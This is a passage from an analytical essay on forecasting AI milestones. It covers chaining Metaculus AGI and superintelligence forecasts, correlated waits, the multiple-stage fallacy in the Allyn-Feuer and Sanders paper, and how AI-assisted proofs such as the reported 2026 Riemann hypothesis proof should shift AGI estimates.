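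The chain from weak AGI gave 69%, or 63% with smooth curves. These estimates are three and nine percentage points below the ceiling, which leaves only that much probability that the stricter AGI exists by the end of 2035 but superintelligence doesn't. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that superintelligence usually follows the stricter AGI within a short time. But they may just reflect the views of different people, since far fewer forecasters answered the question about the gap.

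The choice of AGI definition can matter more if the final event depends on an ability that only some definitions test. Someone asking when AI will run a factory without people needs to know when AI can handle physical work. The weak AGI date is little help with that, but the stricter date is more relevant because its tests include assembling a model car.

### Are the waits linked?

The sixteen dates are equally likely only if the gap is independent of the AGI date. Otherwise, the dates in the table stay the same but their probabilities change. In each extreme case, where the AGI date fully determines the gap, only four of the dates remain possible.

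Suppose the earliest AGI date always comes with the shortest gap, the next earliest with the next shortest, and so on. The remaining dates for superintelligence are November 2026, June 2028, July 2033 and 2084. Two of the four fall by the end of 2030, so the chance of superintelligence by then rises from 38% to 50%. If the order of the gaps is reversed, so that the earliest AGI date comes with the longest gap, the dates are 2076, December 2031, January 2030 and May 2034, and the chance by the end of 2030 drops to 25%.

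With smooth curves, the probability for 2030 is about 54% if the waits move together, 43% if they are independent and 34% if they move in opposite directions. By 2035, the three estimates differ by only about six percentage points. For 2040, long gaps after AGI affect the probability much more than the relationship between the waits does, because a 50-year gap would end after 2040 whenever AGI arrives.

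The link matters even more for the Alzheimer's drug. If all three waits move together, the chance of the drug by the end of 2030 rises from 6% to 25%, because one of the four remaining combinations is fast at every step. The chance by the end of 2040 barely changes, from 48% to 50%. A forecaster who thinks the three waits are equally likely to move together or to be independent can average the two results, which gives about 16% for 2030.

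#### The case for moving together

One reason to expect superintelligence to follow quickly if AGI comes early is that both could have the same cause. If AI is good at speeding up AI research, it shortens the wait for AGI and then the wait for superintelligence. It may also shorten the wait for a scientific milestone, because the skills that make AI good at choosing AI experiments could help it choose experiments in biology.

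The AI Futures Project built this kind of link into its December 2025 model. In 17% of its simulations, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research took less than about 70% as long as the one before, counting only improvements in research taste. The share was 35% among simulations in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027. It was higher partly because some of the model's settings make automation more powerful both before and after that point, and partly because the group specified that AIs which improve quickly at coding tend to improve quickly at research taste. The higher share therefore reflects how strongly the group's assumptions connect the two waits, and isn't independent evidence of a connection.

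Forecasters can also make the same mistake about every step. Astral Codex Ten describes an argument that the recent failures to predict AI progress are "one big correlated failure", because all AI capabilities depend on each other. If people underestimated how well current methods would work, their dates for AGI were probably too late and their gaps between milestones too long. A shared error like this links the waits in a forecast even if one doesn't directly affect the other, because a probability depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on how the world works.

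#### The case for late and then fast

The opposite argument is based on hardware. Suppose AGI takes until 2040 because researchers are missing an important idea, while companies keep building data centres. By the time somebody finds the idea, there is far more computing power to run copies of the AI and train better versions. People call this unused potential a *compute overhang*.

Kokotajlo gave this reason for doubting the link in the AI Futures Project's own model. He thought take-off after a late AGI might be extremely fast, partly because of the hardware accumulated by then. He also expected the first methods that work to use computing power inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvements.

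Altman made a similar argument for OpenAI, which he runs, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that an early AGI was more likely to lead to a slow take-off because there would be less of a hardware overhang, and that coordination seemed easier on shorter timelines. If developers agreed to slow down once AGI existed, the gap after an early AGI would be even longer. OpenAI had an obvious interest in concluding that building AGI soon is safer, but that doesn't affect whether the hardware argument is sound.

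The length of the gap after AGI depends on why AGI is late. Hardware can accumulate while researchers look for a missing idea, but not if a war destroys chip factories or investment collapses. AGI would then arrive late with little spare computing power, so the gap could also be long.

Different definitions of AGI alone can create a similar pattern, because a forecaster with a more demanding definition gives a later date for AGI and a shorter gap between AGI and later milestones.

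For 2030, the argument that the waits move together seems stronger. If AGI arrives within the next few years, it will probably be because current methods kept working and AI sped up research, and both would also speed up later progress. There also isn't much time for unused hardware to accumulate. The overhang argument is stronger for AGI in the late 2030s or 2040s. A forecaster who accepts both arguments would raise the 2030 estimate somewhat above the figure that assumes independent waits and leave the later estimates roughly where they are.

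#### Getting the conditional numbers

Metaculus shows the curves for AGI and for the gap separately, so readers can't tell from the published forecasts which kind of link forecasters believe in. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence a year later, in 2028, while another expects AGI in 2035 and superintelligence twenty years later, in 2055. Combining their answers as if the AGI date and the gap were independent would add superintelligence in 2036 and in 2047 as possibilities, though neither forecaster believes in them. It would be better to add each person's gap to their own AGI date and then combine the totals.

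It would be better still to ask directly, for example, how long the gap will be if weak AGI arrives in 2028. Conditional questions are rare on prediction markets because the operator has to refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met. According to Astral Codex Ten, several companies now sell AI forecasters that will answer such questions at any time. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year before that article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Their answers would be useful as a second opinion on the gap, but they would be a poor substitute for evidence.

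An answer of this kind wouldn't show that early AGI *causes* a short gap. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of a party that is more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy may follow its victory without the party being responsible. Similarly, AGI might arrive early because research methods are very effective, and those methods would also shorten the gap. Delaying AGI by law wouldn't remove them, so it might not lengthen the gap at all. Calculating the odds for a given year requires only the conditional probability, but the cause matters to anyone using the odds to choose a policy.

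### Adding the routes that skip AGI

A chain assumes that the final event can't happen until all the earlier ones have. If it can, the chain gives only part of the probability. Let A be the earlier milestone and B the final event. The full chance of B is

P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A) + P(B|not A) × P(not A).

For the Alzheimer's drug, let A be the arrival of superintelligence by the end of 2040 and B the arrival of the drug by the same date. P(A) is 75%. The drug also arrives in time in 31 of the 48 combinations in which A happens, so P(B|A) is about 65%. The chain sets P(B|not A) to zero, which would mean that human scientists with ordinary AI tools have no chance of finding the drug by then.

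Suppose they have a 20% chance, which is another assumption. The total becomes

0.65 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 53%.

That is still too low, because human scientists could also find the drug in a future where superintelligence arrives. If it came in 2038 and needed eight years to produce a drug, for example, human scientists might get there first. Suppose they have the same 20% chance in every case where superintelligence fails to deliver the drug by the deadline. P(B|A) then rises to about 72%, and the total to

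0.72 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 59%.

The formula works only if A has the same meaning and deadline each time it appears. If P(A) is the chance of superintelligence by 2040, it would be a mistake to estimate P(B|not A) for a world in which superintelligence *never* arrives. A world without superintelligence by 2040 might still have very capable AI by then, including AGI.

Counting only the futures with superintelligence can greatly understate the chance of a mathematical proof. The chain gave superintelligence a 38% chance by the end of 2030, and a conjecture that it could prove in a month would have the same chance. If the conjecture also has a 10% chance of being proved when superintelligence doesn't arrive, the total rises to 44%. If that chance is 50%, the total rises to 69%, and nearly half of it comes from futures that the chain leaves out. The Riemann hypothesis shows why those futures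 should be included. Less than four weeks before Alpöge published the proof he had produced with Claude, on 20 November 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was still September 2027.

For other milestones, the route that skips AGI may hardly matter. On 26 October 2026, 92 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) will happen before AGI. Forecasters on a separate question gave a 4.5% chance that it will have happened by five years after AGI. The second figure should include uploading before AGI, so the route that skips AGI accounts for only about a ninth of it.

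## When does multiplying many steps mislead?

Adding steps to a forecast shrinks the product of their probabilities and makes a small error in each one matter more. In a 2023 paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and concluded that "transformative AGI" had a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, though he was not speaking for the company.

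### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at or below human cost, which they take to be $25 an hour. This excludes superhuman AI that costs more to run and cheap AI that is bad at many jobs. Sanders said they would have given higher odds to AI that was merely as smart as people, or to AI that more than doubled world GDP. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate for AGI as most forecasting questions define it.

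The "Paper" column below gives the paper's estimate for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The last two columns show how much the result changes if failure at every step is a quarter less likely, and if it is half as likely.

| Step | Paper | Failure a quarter less likely | Failure half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 55% | 70% |
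| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 37% | 58% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 59.5% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
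| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 96% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 2.9% | 12% |

The first change adds at most 15 percentage points to every step except running costs, yet the combined probability becomes seven times as large. The second makes it thirty times as large. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. They also admitted that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

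Their ten estimates multiply to the same total as ten steps of about 58% each. Ten steps of 79% each would give 10%, and ten of 93% each would give 50%. Many people would struggle to say whether a technology in the 2040s has a 79% or a 93% chance of working, but over ten steps that difference moves transformative AGI from unlikely to an even bet.

### Trump's six stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people should not use this method of multiplying many steps at all. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, someone can make almost any event look improbable, even one that later happens, by listing enough stages and multiplying their probabilities.

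The standard example is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign for the Republican nomination. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and multiplying the six gives at most about 1.6%.

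By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as later admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

Arbital's explanation lists three errors, one of which is using *unconditional* probabilities for the later stages. Silver knew the probabilities should be conditional, but when he estimated the odds of collecting delegates in March, he probably pictured the weak candidate he saw in August rather than one who had already survived four stages and so was probably not weak.

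Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Trump is a weak candidate, who passes each stage with probability 45%, and a 10% chance that he is a strong one, who passes each with probability 95%. His chance at the first stage is then

0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 50%,

just as Silver assumed. But his chance of passing all six is

0.9 × 0.45⁶ + 0.1 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 8%,

five times what six halves give. If he passes four stages, the chance that he is a strong candidate rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance that he passes the last two is 68%. That is close to the market's figure, although the forecaster began by thinking Trump was probably weak. A low forecast in August 2015 was therefore not necessarily a mistake. The clearer mistake was to expect that a Trump who had won the early votes would still be facing coin flips.

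Early success can also make the later stages easier. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* points out that by January 2016, Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him. People update slowly even when the evidence is in front of them. The Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* argues that analysts committed to the theory that party leaders choose the nominee found it hard to accept the polls. Updating on a success that one has only imagined is probably even harder.

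Another error is to avoid probabilities near one. The market's 75% required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, and both can sound overconfident to a careful forecaster. The resulting error grows with the number of steps. If somebody divides an event with a 90% chance into 24 steps, the steps need to average 99.6% to give the right answer. A forecaster who never goes above 95% gets at most 29%.

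The remaining error is to list a stage as required when it can be avoided. Trump won enough delegates to prevent a convention fight, so he never faced the endgame Silver had described.

### Multiplication is not the problem

The product rule is a theorem, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes jokingly calls the belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

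A jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one third, because if the first bean is blue, the other 99 must be blue too. Multiplying one third by itself 100 times gives practically zero, which is wrong because the multiplication rule requires the chance of each draw given the earlier ones.

Multiplication also has a decent record in practice. Businesses estimate what share of customers will get through each step of a sale and multiply the shares, which usually works better than guessing the final rate. Those conditional probabilities, like the approval rates for new drugs, come from records of earlier cases. A forecaster of transformative AGI has no such records and has to imagine every step.

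There is less evidence that the method generally gives low answers. Yudkowsky based his warning on two cases, Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination and an estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Nobody can check the cryonics estimate yet. Its author replied that two examples were too few to establish a fallacy. He was right, and the Trump case is well known partly because the forecast failed. The reasons for expecting bias are good enough to justify checking the numbers, but not Yudkowsky's conclusion that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology".

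### Does the AGI paper make these errors?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this criticism and argued that it did not apply to them because they had conditioned each step on the ones before it. For example, they gave chip and power production a 46% chance of growing enough, and said their unconditional figure would have been much lower. They also assumed that, compared with other worlds, a world close to transformative AGI would have a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk of natural pandemics.

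They also denied leaving out alternatives. Their steps don't specify a particular kind of algorithm, and the main technical assumption is that the AI will run on semiconductor chips. That defence is fairly strong, because AI can hardly do nearly all human work cheaply without low running costs, robots and a great many chips. Much of the early work could happen without robots, but the AI wouldn't then meet their definition.

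Their conditioning is easier to fault. They gave war a 30% chance of derailing progress, mainly because China might invade Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips. One critic pointed out that 30% makes sense if production stays there, but the fifth step already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, after which losing Taiwan might do less damage. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and said they might have relied too much on where factories are today.

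The same critic raised a problem of timing. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, they will probably happen just before the deadline if they happen at all. That would leave little time for a war or pandemic to interfere, so a 62% chance of derailment looks too high. Sanders replied that derailments come before the technology is ready. In his account, the first five numbers give the chance of success if nothing goes badly wrong, and the other five give the chance that nothing does. This is consistent, but it means that the steps aren't a sequence in time, and that each of the first five probabilities has to be estimated for a world without major disruptions.

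Paul Christiano objected that he couldn't tell which events some of the probabilities referred to. Sanders agreed that war doesn't make AGI impossible, so "no derailment by war" is not strictly a requirement. The possibility of war is one reason to expect a later date, and Christiano thought a list of such reasons should also include reasons to expect an earlier one.

Removing all five derailments raises the total only from 0.4% to 1.1%, so the dispute about them matters less than it seems. Most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps, especially the 16% for running costs. The important question is how closely these steps depend on each other. Better algorithms can make AI cheaper to run, and cheaper AI is more profitable, which gives companies a reason to build chip factories. AI that is good at research could also help with robots and chip design.

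Sanders accepted that earlier AI systems would speed up progress. But he thought AGI couldn't help build the computers needed to train it, because those computers would have to come first. He also expected the parts of research that AI does badly to slow down the rest, and mentioned self-driving cars and radiology, which people had expected AI to automate sooner.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

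Recent evidence is most relevant to the first step. In 2023, Sanders thought it was clear that nobody had the algorithms and data for AGI. Since then, AI systems have produced proofs of famous conjectures, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. A 60% chance of inventing the needed algorithms by 2043 now looks low, although neither the proofs nor the forecast shows that current algorithms can learn almost any job.

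The evidence on the second step is more mixed. AI learns some computer tasks very quickly, but critics such as Patel have doubted that researchers will soon get it to learn from experience as people do.

Suppose the evidence justifies 90% for algorithms and 70% for fast learning. If the other eight numbers stay the same, the total is still only about 1%. Setting both to 100% would raise it to just 1.7%. Progress in mathematics or coding therefore can't change the total much unless it also changes the estimates for costs, robots and chips.

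There is less direct evidence about running costs, robots and chips. Running costs depend heavily on the task, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations took far more computing than its typical mathematical result. The proofs provide almost no evidence about robots. Sanders's own evidence on robots was that companies rarely employ people to operate them remotely, although many people would do it for low wages. That suggests the robots themselves were not good enough, however intelligent the operator. The computing shortage forecast on Astral Codex Ten also supports the concern about chips in the paper.

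The best reason to raise the probabilities of the later steps is indirect evidence from METR's findings at Anthropic, which suggest that AI short of AGI is already speeding up AI research, at least in software. Faster research should make the steps that depend on it more likely, but the findings don't show that anyone can build a chip factory faster.

A reader who raises the odds for running costs to 50%, robots to 80% and chips to 70%, and also raises the odds for the two software steps, gets an overall chance of 18% before accounting for derailments and 7% after. These odds are judgements, but none is extreme, and the final result is about seventeen times the paper's estimate.

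Forecasts of superintelligence imply an even larger revision. The chain built from Metaculus's October 2026 figures gave superintelligence a 69% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Such a system must handle physical tasks too, but there is no limit on its cost. If superintelligence by 2035 led to cheap, widespread AI labour by 2043 in a quarter of cases, the chance of transformative AGI by then would be at least 17%. For the paper's 0.4% to be right, it could do so in no more than about one case in 170. Anyone who accepts the Metaculus figures, even roughly, should reject the paper's estimate. Someone who rejects both the figures and the estimate could still think that AI able to do nearly all work for $25 an hour is unlikely by 2043, but putting the chance below 1% would require great confidence that costs, robots and chips won't improve together.

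### Alternatives can inflate an estimate too

A long list of ways for something to happen can exaggerate its chances just as a long list of requirements can understate them. If there are ten independent routes to an event and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

But if the true chance of each is 2%, the combined chance is only 18%. A forecaster who is reluctant to give an unfamiliar route less than 10% will therefore make the event look likely just by thinking of more routes. Treating related routes as independent adds to the error, as it did with the ten drug candidates. People rarely do this calculation explicitly. They more often say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to assume that it is probable.

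The critic who raised the timing problem showed how sensitive the AGI estimate is to alternatives. He suggested adding three "rerailments", events as extreme as a derailment that would put the world back on track for 2043. For example, the opposite of a depression might bring in enough investment. If each rerailment had a 5% chance of succeeding, the estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%.

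This is a useful test of the paper's structure but weak evidence for 14%, because nearly all of that figure comes from the three invented numbers. The critic conceded that derailment may be much easier than rerailment. If transformative AI would arrive decades after the deadline in most futures, even a large boom might not speed it up enough.

### When the average is not typical

So far, each step has had one number. Froolow, a health economist, studied what happens when people are very unsure about those numbers. He divided the risk of a catastrophe from AI that humans can't control into a series of steps and surveyed 42 people about them. He then ran 5,000 simulations. For each step, a simulation picked one person's answer at random, and it then multiplied the answers together.

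A calculation that ignored the disagreement between respondents gave a risk of 18.7%. But the risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations, and 50% or more in around 5%. The geometric mean, an average that gives very small values more influence, was 1.6%. One very low answer is enough to make the whole product small, and no high answer can offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves a number unchanged.

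Two steps are enough to show the effect. Suppose each step's true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, independently of the other:

- The four possible products are 0.01%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 98.01%, and their average is 25%.
- The median product is 0.99%.

The event is very unlikely in most of these possible worlds, but someone betting on it without knowing which world they are in should still use 25%. The median and the geometric mean describe a typical world, and neither is the probability of the event. Froolow acknowledged that people could dispute whether 1.6% gave the fair betting odds. His stronger point was that finding out which kind of world we live in may be more useful than refining the average further.

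His simulations also mixed answers from different people, which removes any correlation between one person's answers to different steps. If the two steps in the example always had the same chance, both 1% or both 99%, the average product would rise from 25% to 49%.

The same reasoning applies to the 0.4%, which is a single number from a single model. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper has the steps about right and a 10% chance that it has missed how strongly they help each other, in which case transformative AGI has a 50% chance. The reader's overall probability is

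0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.4%.

When multiplying many steps gives a very small product, nearly all of the overall probability of transformative AI comes from the possibility that the forecasting model is wrong. Someone should therefore lower their estimate to that product only if they are also very confident in the list of steps.

### How to check a list of steps

A reader can test any such list, including one with only three links, in four stages:

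1. Write down the event and date that each number refers to. If a step only makes success slower or less likely, it isn't a requirement, and the list should also include things that make success faster or more likely.
2. For each step, try to describe a future in which the final event happens without it. If that is easy, add the probability of that route, and give it a small number if it deserves one.
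3. Imagine learning that all the earlier steps have happened, and think about *why* they did. Then estimate the next one. If the answer is the same as it would be today, there should be a reason.
4. Combine several steps into one and estimate that directly. The answer shouldn't depend much on how finely somebody has divided the problem.

The fourth check is quick to apply to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose numbers for running costs, robots and chips multiply to 4.4%. That is their chance that researchers who already had algorithms that could learn nearly any job faster than a person can would be able to run them cheaply, build the robots and make enough chips by 2043. Someone who would have put that chance at 20% before seeing the three steps has two estimates that can't both be right. Using 20% in place of the three steps would raise the paper's total to 1.8%.

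## Can a scientific milestone arrive before AGI?

A forecast that goes from AGI to superintelligence and then to a famous proof assumes that the events happen in that order. That order apparently didn't hold in autumn 2026, when AI systems produced or helped produce several proofs that mathematicians had thought were years away, while most forecasters still thought AGI had not arrived.

### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

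On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a large language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The newsletter Understanding AI calls this the first time such a model had settled even a somewhat famous problem. Harder problems still seemed out of reach in August, when a team at Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude quickly gave up and turned to a similar-sounding question.

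OpenAI's next big result was on the Navier–Stokes equations. The problem is whether, under these equations, the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid can grow without limit. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two other researchers had solved a related problem. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related set of fluid equations. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages, and found a case in which the flow breaks down. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

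OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September. The agents ran on a model the public could not use, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that in the agents' example, a smooth outside force sets a resting fluid in motion, and that OpenAI says this example matches two of the answers the official problem allows.

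On 6 October, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, one of them about a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture (about rotating a needle in as little space as possible) in any number of dimensions, a disproof of a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can be, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory "exists". Physicists use Yang–Mills theory for three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it exists is the first part of another Millennium problem. Critics dispute that OpenAI proved existence in the sense the problem requires. The second part, the mass gap, is still open.

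Levent Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. The hypothesis is that prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the method. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. His timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November, so the work took about six weeks. The next day, two independent groups said they had "full confidence" in the Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

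Metaculus was still collecting forecasts on both of its AGI questions on 26 October, so both were open at the time of the first three announcements. The Riemann proof could not have resolved either question, because neither list of tests includes proving a theorem. Shane Legg was still giving odds on AGI afterwards, so not everyone had concluded that it had arrived.

Metaculus can backdate AGI's arrival, so a question that is still open doesn't guarantee that AGI came later. A straight line between the October lower quartile and median gives about a 29% chance that a weak AGI was already public by 20 November. The chance is much lower for the stricter AGI question, whose lower quartile was March 2028.

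### What forecasters had expected

In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58%. By November 2025, forecasters on the site were less optimistic, with a median date of September 2031 for the next solution. That month, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) stood at 38%.

The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were much further off. On 8 November 2025, the Metaculus median was April 2044, with quartiles of June 2030 and February 2075, according to the list of similar questions on casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). If forecasters spread the first 25% of their probability evenly up to June 2030, they gave about a 6% chance to a proof by 20 November 2026, so they were surprised but had not ruled it out.

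Traders on Manifold were somewhat more optimistic. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 75% chance to no proof, 20% to a collaboration between people and AI, and 3% to an AI model alone. The market had very little play money behind it, but its traders guessed correctly that any proof would come from a collaboration. By June, another Manifold market, copied on the prediction-market site Coinrithm, gave AI a 41.9% chance of resolving the hypothesis before 2035.

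The autumn's results moved the forecasts, but not nearly enough. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus date was still in the 2040s in July and had moved to 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might manage a proof by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, told the Forecasting Research Institute there was a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

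Claude did worse than any of them. It put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A median of mid-2035 would imply about 0.9% for those 40 days if the chance were the same every day. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was ignoring the fact that people rarely ask about a proof within 40 days unless something has happened.

Public forecasts of mathematical results have a related weakness, because laboratories can know the answer first. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that its models had produced the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September, nearly seven weeks before the announcement. Anyone who updated only on published results during that period would have missed the proof.

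After the Riemann proof, traders may have made the opposite mistake. On Kalshi, the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. (P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he also thought 5% had been too low. He considered the new price of 16% for a verified answer before 2027, then 37 days away, too high.

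### Why the chain got the order wrong

A forecaster who makes AGI a precondition for a proof sets P(proof without AGI) to zero. In the chain built from Metaculus's October figures, the earliest of the sixteen dates for superintelligence was November 2026. If a proof took another month, the chain's probability of one by 20 November was zero. Its median, about 2032, was closer to the truth than the direct forecast of 2035, but only because the chain allowed so little time for superintelligence.

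Published forecasts gave reason to doubt that the chance of a milestone arriving before AGI was zero. Based on the November 2025 forecast, the estimated chance of a Riemann proof before each of the four equally likely dates for weak AGI averages about 15%, if the two events are independent. This is a rough estimate because the forecasts come from different dates, but it holds even though the forecasters expected the proof in the 2040s.

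Requiring AGI before a scientific milestone had seemed reasonable because people ranked problems by how hard they are for humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* (2024), the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". By contrast, Metaculus wrote tests for weak AGI that are "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human" (*When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested*).

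A system has to pass every test in such a list, so AGI can't arrive until AI has mastered the last of them. If T1, T2, ..., Tn are the dates on which AI first masters each required ability, then

T(AGI) ≥ the latest of T1, T2, ..., Tn.

AI could prove a very hard theorem before AGI arrives, because a proof needs only mathematical abilities. Suppose a definition of AGI lists ten abilities, one of which is proving very hard theorems, and AI is equally likely to master them in any order. Theorem proving then has a 90% chance of arriving before AGI, since it would come last in only one case out of ten. If progress in one area speeds up the others, the delays between them shrink, but these odds stay the same as long as no ability is more likely than the rest to come last.

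The order in which AGI and a scientific milestone arrive isn't random, but difficulty for humans is only part of the evidence about it. A famous proof is much harder than an SAT paper, which is a reason to expect it later. However, a computer can check proofs automatically, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of them. Assembling a model car may be easier for a person than proving a famous theorem, but a robot has to practise with real parts or a good simulation. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the order separately for each milestone.

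Metaculus's question about the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence doesn't let forecasters enter a negative gap, in which superintelligence comes first, because its scale starts at 0.033 months, or about one day. They have to put any probability of that outcome in the lowest category, along with gaps of less than a day. That category held 2.1% on casens's question in November 2024, slightly more than in July 2025.

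Under Metaculus's rules, superintelligence could arrive before weak AGI, making the gap between them negative, although this sounds absurd if AGI means a step on the way to superintelligence. A superintelligent system could fail to qualify as weak AGI because its training data included too many SAT papers. A scale that excludes negative gaps probably adds little error to forecasts of superintelligence, but it would be a serious problem for forecasts of scientific milestones. It would be safer to ask directly which event will happen first, as Metaculus already does for mind uploading and AGI.

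### What should the proof do to AGI dates?

The proof is evidence about AGI only if it was more likely in a world where AGI is close than in one where it isn't. Let A be the arrival of AGI by the end of 2028, and let R be an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Bayes' rule gives

P(A|R) = P(R|A) × P(A) ÷ [P(R|A) × P(A) + P(R|not A) × P(not A)].

Suppose the chance of A before the proof was 30%, about what the October forecast for Metaculus's stricter AGI question implies. Suppose also that the proof had a 10% chance if AGI is that close and a 5% chance if it isn't. The revised probability is

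0.10 × 0.30 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 46%.

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the answer. Here the proof was twice as likely if AGI is close, so the odds of A double, from 3:7 to 6:7. Keeping the first likelihood at 10% and changing the second gives very different results:

| Chance of the proof if AGI is not close | Likelihood ratio | Revised chance of AGI by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
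| 1% | 10 | 81% |
| 5% | 2 | 46% |
| 10% | 1 | 30% |

People who agree that the proof was surprising can therefore disagree about what it implies. In the last row, the proof had a one-in-ten chance either way, so it doesn't change the odds on AGI.

Legg's change from 50% to 65% for AGI before 2028 multiplied his odds by about 1.9. According to Inc. Russia, he made it after several scientific results in the second half of November, so the Riemann proof alone probably had a smaller effect. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 would raise a 30% forecast to about 44%. The odds on Kalshi for P versus NP rose by a factor of 19, from 5% to 50%, but P versus NP has much more in common with the Riemann hypothesis than AGI does. Some traders may also have been reacting to rumours of another proof.

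Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. The October forecasts came after the Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts, so they already reflected some of this progress. Doubling the odds for each of the four announcements would raise a 30% probability to 87%, but that would be justified only if each result was still a surprise given the ones before it. Alpöge's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's October results, and all the systems came from the same period of rapid progress, so the later announcements should raise the odds by less.

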